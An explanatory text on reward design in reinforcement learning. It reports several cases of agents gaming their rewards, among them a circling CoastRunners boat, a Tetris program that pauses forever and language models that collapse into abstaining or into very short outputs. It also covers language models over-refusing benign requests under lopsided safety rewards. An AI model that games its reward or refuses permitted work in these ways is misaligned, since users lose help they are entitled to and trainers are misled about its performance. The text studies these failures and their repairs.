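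A penalty for undelivered energy can still work if it also covers the steps left when the episode ends. Suppose the agent that was penalised only for losses now also loses 2 points per undelivered MWh. If a blackout after the first step is penalised for just one step without power, crashing the grid loses 5 + 190 = 195 points, far fewer than the 10,080 lost by running it. If the agent is instead penalised at once for all 2,015 remaining steps, crashing loses 382,855 points and running the grid is clearly better. Even a small penalty is then enough, since anything above 5/95, or about 0.053 points per MWh, makes supplying the town lose fewer points than abandoning it.

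A single penalty for a blackout has the same effect if it is large enough. *Gym-ANM* (Henry and Ernst, 2021), a toolkit for simulating local electricity networks, uses a reward much like the one in this example. At each step the agent loses points for energy losses and for exceeding the network's operating limits, but the step's reward can't fall below −r, where r is a number the designer sets. If the grid collapses, the agent receives −r/(1 − γ). In the example network r is 100 and γ is 0.995, so the agent loses 20,000 points. This equals the discounted total of receiving the minimum reward, −100, at every step forever, so the agent can never improve its return by ending the episode.

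Henry and Ernst also count as a loss any renewable energy that the agent stops a wind or solar farm from producing. Without that term, the agent could reduce the heat in the lines by shutting down wind farms.

A penalty that works in one reward function can be far too small in another. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021) subtracts only 100 points for a failed grid, but its rewards are normally positive. Each line contributes 0.95 minus its current as a fraction of its limit, so 20 lines at half their limits earn 20 × 0.45 = 9 points a step. An agent that crashes such a grid loses all its future rewards as well as the 100 points. If the reward were −5 per step instead, the same penalty would give −105 for an early crash against −10,080 for a full week, so the agent would still crash.

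### How the power-network contests keep score

The best-known tests of these ideas are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French transmission operator RTE began in 2019. Entrants submit agents that control a simulated grid by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations and, in later editions, changing how much power the generators produce. Electricity demand follows a schedule that the agents don't control, and the game ends as soon as any demand goes unmet.

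The 2019 contest gave an agent zero if the network failed and otherwise scored it on how lightly it loaded the lines. Later contests add up costs. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski et al., 2022) describes three of them. The cost of losses is the energy lost as heat, multiplied by the current price of electricity. The cost of operation covers the agent's interventions, such as changing a generator's output or using a battery. The cost of a blackout is all the energy the agent still had to supply in that scenario, multiplied by the price.

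An agent gains nothing by crashing early, because the penalty for a blackout covers the rest of the scenario. In the example town, at a price of 1 point per MWh, the penalty for a week of losses is 10,080 points. The penalty for a blackout after the first step is 5 points for losses plus 95 × 2,015 = 191,425 for energy not supplied, about 19 times as much. Serré and colleagues conclude that an agent that completes a scenario will always beat one that doesn't, however cheaply the second one operated.

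The organisers then convert the costs to a scale from −100 to 100. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, give these fixed points for the 2020 contest:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −100 | Blackout at the very start |
| 0 | Same cost as an agent that does nothing |
| 80 | Scenario completed |
| 100 | Scenario completed, with operating costs a further 20% lower |

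"Doing nothing" here means leaving the network's connections and the generators' schedules unchanged. Electricity keeps flowing, unlike when an agent ships nothing. Doing nothing is often sensible, but it usually isn't enough for a whole scenario. Serré and colleagues say of their own contest that "having a positive score is already pretty good".

An entrant's final score in 2020 was the average over 24 test weeks, two from each month of the year. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 in the one where an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines and 51.06 in the one that tested unfamiliar mixes of energy sources. An expert system that the organisers supplied for comparison scored about 25 in the first track. An agent could average roughly 59 by completing about three quarters of its weeks at 80 points each and matching the do-nothing agent in the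 rest, so the score isn't the percentage of weeks completed.

The contest score measures an agent's performance, but entrants may write their own reward functions for training. Kelly and colleagues advise that a reward should generally reflect the final goal, but add that a hand-crafted one may work better. The *Reward* page in the documentation for Grid2Op, the contest's simulator, lists 16 ready-made reward functions, including one for episode length and one for economic cost. The contest score has a reserved name in the program, which overwrites any attempt to change the score.

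The 2021 design with the 100-point penalty replaced a simpler rule of +1 for each step survived and −1 for failure. The simpler rule favours keeping the grid running, but it gives the agent the same +1 whether the lines are cool or close to overheating, so the reward gives no warning before a failure. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tried several rewards before settling on one that combines a survival reward, which grows as the episode goes on, with terms for line loads and the type of action.

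The choice among reasonable rewards may matter less than such efforts suggest. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the same algorithm and several published reward functions. The agents earned quite different episode rewards but survived for nearly the same number of steps. One likely explanation is that a blackout ends the episode, so any reward that is positive at most steps already favours survival. The comparison doesn't show that the rewards are equally good at reducing costs, and at least one agent still seemed to be improving when training stopped after 100,000 interactions.

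### Full marks for a dead grid

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, designed a reward specifically to avoid early crashes. They warn that if rewards are mostly negative, the agent may learn to crash the system early in the episode and so stop its losses from mounting. Their reward is therefore never negative in normal operation. It is 0 if the agent attempts an illegal or erroneous action. Otherwise it is

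R = (MaxLoss − Loss) / MaxLoss

where MaxLoss is the total power generated multiplied by the marginal cost of electricity, and Loss is the difference between power generated and power consumed, multiplied by the same cost. If MaxLoss is 0, the formula would divide by zero, and they set R to 1.

The cost of electricity appears in every term, so it cancels out. If G is generation and L is consumption, then R = (G − (G − L)) / G = L / G, the share of generated power that reaches a customer.

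For the example town, a shipment of 100 MWh earns a reward of 95/100 = 0.95. A shipment of 50 MWh would earn 48.75/50 = 0.975. With no generation, MaxLoss is 0 and the agent would earn 1, the highest possible reward. Taken alone, the formula therefore ranks the three shipments in the same order as the penalty that started this section, with shipping nothing ranked highest. It also gives a reward of 1 whenever the marginal cost of electricity is zero, regardless of how much energy the lines waste.

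The agent can't collect these rewards because a separate rule in Grid2Op ends the episode if any customer's demand goes unmet. A full week at 0.95 a step earns about 1,915 points, while an agent that shut down the grid in its first step could earn at most 1. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues also let their agent disconnect generators but not customers.

The reward seems to have worked in that simulator. An agent that did nothing completed only 3 of the 20 scenarios. One version of the trained agent practised on 18 of them and, when an opponent disconnected lines during training, learned to complete all 20 reliably after about 100,000 training steps on average. But this result depends on the ending rule as well as the formula. With the same formula in a simulator where the agent could cut off customers and carry on, a week without any electricity would earn 2,016 points, about 100 more than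 a week of full supply.

The 2021 reward for spare line capacity has the same weakness. Each line adds the most reward when it carries no current, so an idle grid would score the maximum if the episode were allowed to continue.

### Current practice

In the 2026 edition of the contest, 80% of an agent's score comes from operating costs and 20% from the share of available renewable energy it uses, according to *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026). The operating score is still −100 for immediate failure and 0 for doing nothing. It reaches 80 when the agent's cost matches that of a simple policy that only reconnects lines, run on an imaginary network where overloaded lines never switch off.

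Their controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test and scored 64.39. In an earlier round it had completed only 184 but scored 72.93. They haven't found the reason for the difference, but survival alone evidently doesn't determine the score. In their own trials on 764 other scenarios, the controller completed 706, compared with 152 for doing nothing.

At each step, this controller simulates possible actions ten minutes ahead instead of learning its decisions from a reward. It compares the actions using a cost function that its designers wrote, which covers overloaded lines, unused renewable energy and changes to generators' output. If the simulation ends in a blackout, the cost is infinite and no improvement elsewhere can outweigh it, so the designers don't have to work out how large a penalty or bonus would be enough.

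Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components and found no detectable benefit. A program that suggested extra actions did not measurably improve the score, and a learned value function only matched the hand-written cost. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They caution that these results apply to the models they tested, not to learned control in general.

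Part of the controller's success depends on a contest rule under which the simulated opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever the network isn't too heavily loaded. When its designers turned this behaviour off, attacks across the 764 trials rose from 62 to 2,378, and completed scenarios fell from 706 to 679. They acknowledge that the benefit comes from the contest's rule, and that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the missing one.

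## Rewards that can be earned without doing the task

People call a reward function "trivial" in three senses. The win/loss reward for chess is trivial to write, because a few lines of code specify what the designer wants. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does is mathematically trivial, because every policy is optimal. The penalty for transmitting electricity is trivial to satisfy, because the agent gets the best possible score by leaving the power off.

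### When doing nothing scores best

The *null policy*, written π₀, is the policy of taking no effective action. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π under the written reward, an agent can satisfy the reward without doing the task when

J(π₀) ≥ J(π) for every policy π that does the task.

A reward can be earned without doing the task if some policy π₀ that doesn't do the task scores at least as high as every policy that does. The designer has to define "does the task" without referring to the reward, for instance as supplying a town with 95 MWh. Ties count as failures of the reward. For example, if a chess agent's task is to win but it only loses points for defeats, it scores the same for a draw as for a win.

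A reward can give a low score for doing nothing and still be earned without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, mentions a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter. The robot scores badly if it does nothing, because the clutter stays in view, but it can score well by hiding things under the tables.

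The condition also covers every policy, including those a particular agent will never find. An agent can therefore end up idle even though its reward favours doing the task, as some of the language models below did.

### The reward that explains everything

Constant rewards come up mainly in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program watches an agent and infers the reward function the agent is maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits them with being the first to notice that a reward of zero everywhere could explain the observations.

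Suppose the program watches the corridor robot go from A to B to C. A reward of 10 for entering C explains this, since going right is then optimal. A reward of 0 for every step explains it equally well, because every policy then has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal. An agent trained on the zero reward would learn nothing from it, since tossing a coin or pacing between A and B forever would be as good as going right.

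Watching the robot for longer doesn't rule out the zero reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can run a series of experiments on the agent in different environments. Even these experiments can't rule it out, because an agent with zero reward could do anything in any environment. The paper's definition of successful identification therefore makes an exception for agents whose true reward is constant.

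To get a useful answer, the program needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of methods that pick the reward under which departing from that behaviour lowers the return the most. A single wrong turn lowers the corridor robot's return when C is worth 10 points but not when every reward is zero, so the rule rejects the zero reward. The program also has to limit the size of the rewards, because otherwise it could make the same mistake lower the return further simply by putting 1,000 points at C. Ng and Russell add a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero in all but a few states, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

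If the reward is a constant other than zero, every policy is optimal only if the agent can't change how long it collects the reward. The grid agents could change this by causing a blackout.

### A reward the agent never reaches

A sparse reward can look the same as a constant one during training. Suppose a door opens only if the agent chooses the correct one of two buttons twenty times in a row, and the reward is 1 for opening the door and 0 otherwise. An agent that presses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. After 10,000 episodes, there is a 99% chance that it has never received a reward of 1 and that its table of estimates still contains only zeros.

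But this reward does distinguish between policies. The correct sequence earns 1 and every other sequence earns 0, so the agent would learn if it ever opened the door. The designer could start some episodes after nineteen correct presses, when a random press succeeds half the time, and then move the start further back. This doesn't help with a constant reward, because every sequence earns the same amount. To tell the two apart, the designer can work out one correct sequence by hand and check its score.

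### Pausing Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays old Nintendo games without using reinforcement learning. It records a person playing for a short time, finds values in the console's memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the position in a level, and then searches for button presses that raise them.

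Tom Murphy's game-playing program never completed a line in Tetris, and he rates its placement of the pieces as worse than random. He suggests that it stacked them quickly because each piece earned a few points. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

The program had also paused Bubble Bobble, an action game. Murphy's explanation is that some memory values, such as the position in the music, keep rising while the game is paused, so the program probably counts a pause as modest progress. It never resumed play in Tetris, but in Bubble Bobble the pauses were useful. It once waited for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising continuation, then resumed play and killed three monsters.

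Pausing Tetris became the best option the program could find only after its earlier moves had left it in a hopeless position. It was probably not the best policy for the whole game, since a competent player would have kept raising the score.

The program could pause the game because the person in the recording had pressed the same button to start it. Murphy considered banning the button but disliked the idea, and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead. A ban would have prevented this pause, but the measure of progress would still have included values that rise no matter how badly the program plays.

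### Refusing harmless requests

A language model can avoid the task by refusing, saying "I don't know" or returning an empty answer. If training deducts a point for every harmful response and gives 0 for everything else, a model that refuses every request earns 0, the highest possible score. Designers therefore reward helpful answers too, and the size of that reward relative to the penalty determines whether the model answers requests that could be either harmless or harmful.

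*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives exact values for two such reward functions, used on requests that include an image:

| Request | Refusing, first version | Answering, first version | Refusing, revised | Answering, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

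In the first version, refusing an ambiguous request always earns 1.5 points more than answering it, whatever the image shows. The designers deliberately made the values lopsided. The revised version makes answering worth 0.7 points more and adds a reward for using keywords from a reference solution.

The first version also encourages refusal when a model can't tell a risky request from a benign one. If the probability that a request is risky is p, refusing earns 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p. Refusing earns more whenever p is above one third, so the model maximizes its reward by refusing even some requests that are almost twice as likely to be benign as risky. Without the keyword reward, the revised values would raise this threshold only to 0.36.

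Models often judge a request by its surface features. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are ordinary words in database programming but can trigger a refusal. It fixes this by extracting the harmless parts of harmful training prompts and building benign prompts around them, so that the same words also appear in requests the model should answer. A general collection of benign prompts worked much worse and led to strong over-refusal.

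Other fixes change the reward itself. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model on benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and rewards it separately for recognising in its reasoning that the prompt is harmless and for giving a correct, helpful answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to look for a benign reading of an ambiguous prompt. It reports that rewarding only the outcome was not enough to teach one model both safety and helpfulness.

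Safety training doesn't have to cause much over-refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) tested two models on 913 harmless prompts from a set designed to provoke refusals. The original model refused 1.33% of them and the safety-trained version refused 1.86%, a difference of about five prompts. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it began like a standard refusal, so it could miss refusals that were worded differently. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty for harm.

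### Declining to answer

Penalties for wrong answers are meant to stop models from guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they could abstain and that wrong answers would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. The researchers then built the penalty into training, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer.

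If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses λ, an answer with probability q of being correct earns q − λ(1 − q) on average. This is above zero when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the model should be surer before it answers when the penalty is larger. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 95% for λ = 20.

On competition mathematics problems, a small model trained in this way gave these results, with the last two columns showing its score per 100 problems under two different penalties:

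| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Score if a mistake loses 1 point | Score if a mistake loses 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 60 | 35 |

The model trained with λ = 10 abstained on 34% of the problems. That is far too cautious if a mistake loses one point, but it gives the best score of the three if a mistake loses ten.

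Heavier penalties led the model to abstain too often on logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is lying. With λ = 10, the abstention rate on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

A model that abstains on every puzzle earns 0 under the λ = 20 rule. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with λ = 10 under that rule, it earned 0.559 per puzzle. The λ = 20 reward therefore favoured answering some of the puzzles, but training on it still ended in the null policy of always abstaining.

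*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can make a model less likely to answer even questions it would probably get right. In one of the paper's simulations, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5. Half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that starts by answering nearly everything loses much more on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones. If the same parameters affect its tendency to answer both kinds, training reduces that tendency for both.

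The model then has difficulty recovering. Each update to its readiness to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.008 when p is 0.008. Once the model has almost stopped answering, the points it could gain on easy questions hardly affect the updates. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour, but the penalty's pull towards answering shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve makes the model appear to be improving.

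Che and colleagues confirmed this with a small language model on trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers made it answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The result was the same in all three runs. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

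A larger model also stopped answering within ten steps and recovered about 6,000 steps later, though this was a single run. The temporary spike at λ = 10 in the puzzle experiment may be a faster version of the same pattern. In both trivia experiments, the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse, so the result may not carry over to refusals in free text.

The way training compares answers can also change the penalty's effect. One common method samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 responses abstain, the remaining one gets +3.87 if it is correct and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the method pushes the model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, however large the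 penalty is. If all 16 responses abstain, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, just as with a constant reward.

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. The system abstains only in use, when c is below λ/(1 + λ). With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

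αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term rewards accurate confidence, and α sets the extra reward for a correct answer. Without the αY term, a model could exploit the repaired reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. On a question the model gets right 30% of the time, that answer earns 1, while an honest attempt with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average. Setting α to 2 raises the honest attempt's average to 1.39 and leaves the deliberate mistake at 1. With this value, the small model's coverage, the share of questions it would answer in use, rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

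Mohamadi and colleagues found otherwise. Whenever mistakes were penalised, their method scored higher on the mathematics problems than a model trained to state its confidence. The two results don't directly conflict, because Che and colleagues read confidence from the model's internal activity and didn't test confidence stated in words.

Mohamadi and colleagues also combine the models, giving each question first to the cautious one trained with λ = 10 and passing it to a less cautious one whenever the answer is "I don't know". On the mathematics problems, this method got 90% right and 10% wrong, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Leaving out the model trained without a penalty reduced wrong answers to 6.9% and correct ones to 88.5%.

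### Cutting the reasoning short

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, which takes time and computing power. A common way to shorten them is to give a correct answer 1 − kn points and a wrong answer 0, where n is the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and k is a small number. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty like this often makes models perform worse.

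A reward that penalises length can teach a model to answer too soon. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − k × (tokens of reasoning) and a wrong answer earns 0. A model solves a problem 90% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 60% of the time with 200. At k = 0.0001, the long attempt earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average and the short one earns 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588, so the short attempt scores higher even though it fails four times as often. At k = 0.00025, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns nothing, the same as a wrong one. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes this effect and warns that accuracy "collapses sharply" once answers become too short for the model's ability.

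A length penalty is more dangerous when it also applies to wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the penalty is k = 0.0001 per token, and a model has only a 5% chance of solving a hard problem with 4,000 tokens. An attempt then earns 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.35 on average. An empty answer earns 0, so the model gets more reward by not trying. If only correct answers lose points for length, the same attempt earns 0.05 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.03 on average, which is more than an empty answer earns.

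*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several repairs that follow this logic. One method penalises length only in correct answers, or turns the penalty off when accuracy drops. Another continuously adjusts the penalty as accuracy changes, and a third limits the reward for brevity to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the lengths of correct answers to the same question and adjusts for how many attempts succeeded, so that the pressure to be brief is stronger on easy questions.

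Short reasoning can have causes other than a faulty length penalty. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when the reward depended only on the final label. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model for choosing the better of two research ideas in the right format. Late in training, the model's output fell to 9 tokens, while its reward recovered to about the earlier level.

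Both papers call this reward hacking. The term is fair if people needed the explanations, for example to check a moderator's decision. If they needed only the label, a model that gives it just as accurately in 9 tokens has done the task with less computation. A designer therefore has to track accuracy as well as length.

### When doing nothing is right

Doing nothing is often the right choice. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues note that leaving a power grid unchanged is usually better unless a change is expected to bring a clear gain. A language model should likewise refuse some requests and admit that it doesn't know some answers.

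The null policy does nothing, whatever happens. A reward for keeping customers supplied gives it full credit only in the 3 of 20 simulated scenarios that it completes, and much less in the rest. A reward consisting only of a penalty for each switching operation gives it a perfect score in all 20, because the penalty scores justified inaction and neglect the same.

Penalising inaction leads an agent to act when it should not. An agent that loses a point whenever it leaves a power grid alone will operate switches unnecessarily, and a model that loses a point for every refusal will help with harmful requests.

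To judge whether an agent should have acted when it didn't, the designer needs to know what would have happened if it had. The score for an abstention doesn't show this, because it is 0 whether the model would have been right or wrong. To find out, Che and colleagues had their model attempt each of the 500 trivia questions 256 times. Doing this at every training step would be slow, but they needed it only at occasional checkpoints to show that the model was declining questions it could answer.

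## Rewards for intermediate steps

Under a sparse reward, an agent can take a very long time to succeed by chance. The coin-tossing robot needs 6 moves on average to reach the end of its corridor, two steps away, but it would need 10,100 if the end were 100 steps away. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, which give the agent points for progress toward the goal. Wiewiora's encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (2017) traces the technique to animal training and describes it as a supplement to a task's natural reward, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance.

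The agent maximises the total of both rewards. If it can collect the shaping rewards over and over, they can outweigh the task.

### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, it rode in circles.

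Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. Riding in a circle with a radius of 10 metres brings the bicycle 20 metres closer on one half of each lap and takes it 20 metres farther away on the other half, so each lap earns 20 points. After 51 laps, the circling agent has more points than it would have earned by riding straight to the goal. If it also lost 1 point for each metre it moved away, its total for each lap would be zero.

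OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in the video game CoastRunners that also ended up circling. Players are supposed to finish a race, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing ability and used it as the reward. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

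Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description fits Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle better, because they chose to reward progress. The CoastRunners points came with the game, which doesn't directly reward progress around the course, so OpenAI's researchers would have had to add a reward for racing as well as deal with the targets.

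### A loop worth 300 points

Suppose a designer rewards a boat for finishing a race. The boat earns 50 points for crossing the finish line, which takes 200 steps and ends the episode. It can also earn 3 points every ten steps by circling in a lagoon. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a boat that circles throughout earns 300 points.

The designer might respond by raising the prize:

| Policy | Prize of 50 | Prize of 400 |
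|---|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | 50 | 400 |
| Circle for all 1,000 steps | 300 | 300 |
| Circle for 800 steps, then finish | 290 | 640 |

With a prize of 50, finishing is never worthwhile, because the boat could earn 60 points by circling for the 200 steps that the course takes. With a prize of 400, the boat finishes, but as late as it can. A larger prize can't fix this, because the boat gets the prize whether it finishes early or late, and circling first earns it extra points.

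Rewarding each target only once would end the loop. Hahsler's lecture slides, *Reward Engineering*, describe small one-time rewards for milestones such as picking up a key or opening a door. The agent's state must then record which milestones it has passed. Hahsler warns that agents can still exploit such rewards, and that a badly chosen milestone can misdirect them.

### Subtracting for retreat

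In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general way to reward progress without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, that estimates how promising the state is. Each step then earns its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. A move to a more promising state usually earns extra points, and a move back usually loses them.

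Hahsler suggests using the negative distance to the goal as the potential. In the corridor, this gives −2 in A, −1 in B and 0 in C. With γ = 0.9, the added rewards are:

| Move | Added reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B back to A | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |
| A into the wall | 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 |

The robot now earns a reward on its first step to the right. Going straight to C has a return of 1.1 + 0.9 × (1 + 10) = 11, up from 9. The return from tossing a coin rises from 6.47 to 8.47, and the return from pacing between A and B forever rises from 0 to 2. Every policy gains exactly 2 points, so the ranking stays the same. The bonus of 2 points for every move, by contrast, made pacing the best policy.

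The proof takes only a few lines, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, its three added rewards are:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

In the sum, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum that collapses like this is called a *telescoping sum*. After T steps, it equals

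γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer makes the first term zero by giving every final state a potential of 0. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on where the episode starts. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the optimal ones stay optimal. The same argument applies from any later state, so the best action in each state also stays the same.

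An agent that bumps into the wall forever earns 0.2 points each time, for a discounted total of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 points, the same amount that every other policy gains. As Bahrpeyma explains, the theorem implies only that an agent can't get ahead of other policies by looping, though it is commonly misread to mean that a loop earns no shaping reward.

For the boat, the designer can remove the target points and use the percentage of the course completed as the potential, without discounting. If the lagoon lies between 30% and 33% of the way round, the boat gains 3 points and then loses them on each circle, so a hundred circles add up to 0 instead of 300. A boat that races to the finish gains points all the way round, loses them at the finish line, where the potential falls to 0, and keeps the prize of 50.

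### How the episode ends

The cancellation depends on taking points away from a boat as it crosses the finishing line, and the same rule has to apply however else an episode ends.

Suppose the designer sets the potential to 0 at the finish but not when the time limit ends the episode. A boat that parks at 99% of the course until step 1,000 keeps its 99 points, while a boat that finishes ends up with 50, so the optimal policy is to stop just before the line. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the leftover amount as γᴴΦ(s_H), where H is the step at which the episode stops. This amount can change which policy is best because the last state depends on the agent's policy.

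To prevent this, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) sets the potential to zero at a time-out as well. The parked boat then loses its 99 points on the last step and ends with zero.

As *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode gives every failed run the same return if only the goal earns a reward. A boat that nearly finished scores no better than one that never left the start. The paper's method keeps the potential at the end of an episode, which gives credit for near misses but loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

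Discounting affects how much the leftover matters. With γ = 0.99, the 99 points that the parked boat keeps after 1,000 steps are worth only 0.004 points when discounted back to the start. In short episodes, or without discounting, the designer can't ignore the leftover.

### When other bonuses are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an added reward doesn't have the potential form, it changes the optimal policy in some environment with the same states and actions. The designer can still multiply all rewards by a positive number without changing the optimal policy.

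Other bonuses can be harmless, depending on the rest of the reward. Suppose the corridor robot gets 0.1 points each time it moves from A to B, and loses nothing for going back. With 10 points at C and γ = 0.9, going straight to C earns 9.1 and pacing forever earns about 0.53, so the bonus is harmless. If C is worth only 0.3 points, going straight there earns 0.37 and pacing still earns about 0.53, so the robot paces forever and never reaches C.

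A designer who knows the environment can therefore use a wider range of bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But designers often use reinforcement learning because they can't work out the consequences of actions in advance, and in those cases a form of bonus that is safe in every environment is more useful.

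Hahsler calls one-time milestone rewards a simplified version of potential-based shaping, but they lack its guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, because the agent keeps them. If the agent loses 0.1 points per step and earns 2 for picking up a key, a 19-step detour to fetch the key increases its total reward even when the door is already open. With a potential that rises by 2 when the agent has the key, the agent would have to give those points back at the end, so it would only lose points by taking the detour.

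### Captured pieces as a potential

The capture bonuses for chess become safe if the bonus for each move is the change in a potential, Φ. Φ is the value of the pieces the agent has taken minus the value of those it has lost, with a queen still worth 0.5, and it is set to 0 when the game ends. Future rewards are not discounted.

Taking the queen still earns 0.5 points at once, but the agent loses them when the game ends. If the agent can either give checkmate immediately or take the queen and then win with probability q and otherwise lose, checkmate is worth 1 and taking the queen is worth 2q − 1. Checkmate is therefore better unless the later win is certain. With ordinary bonuses, the agent would take the queen whenever q was above 0.75.

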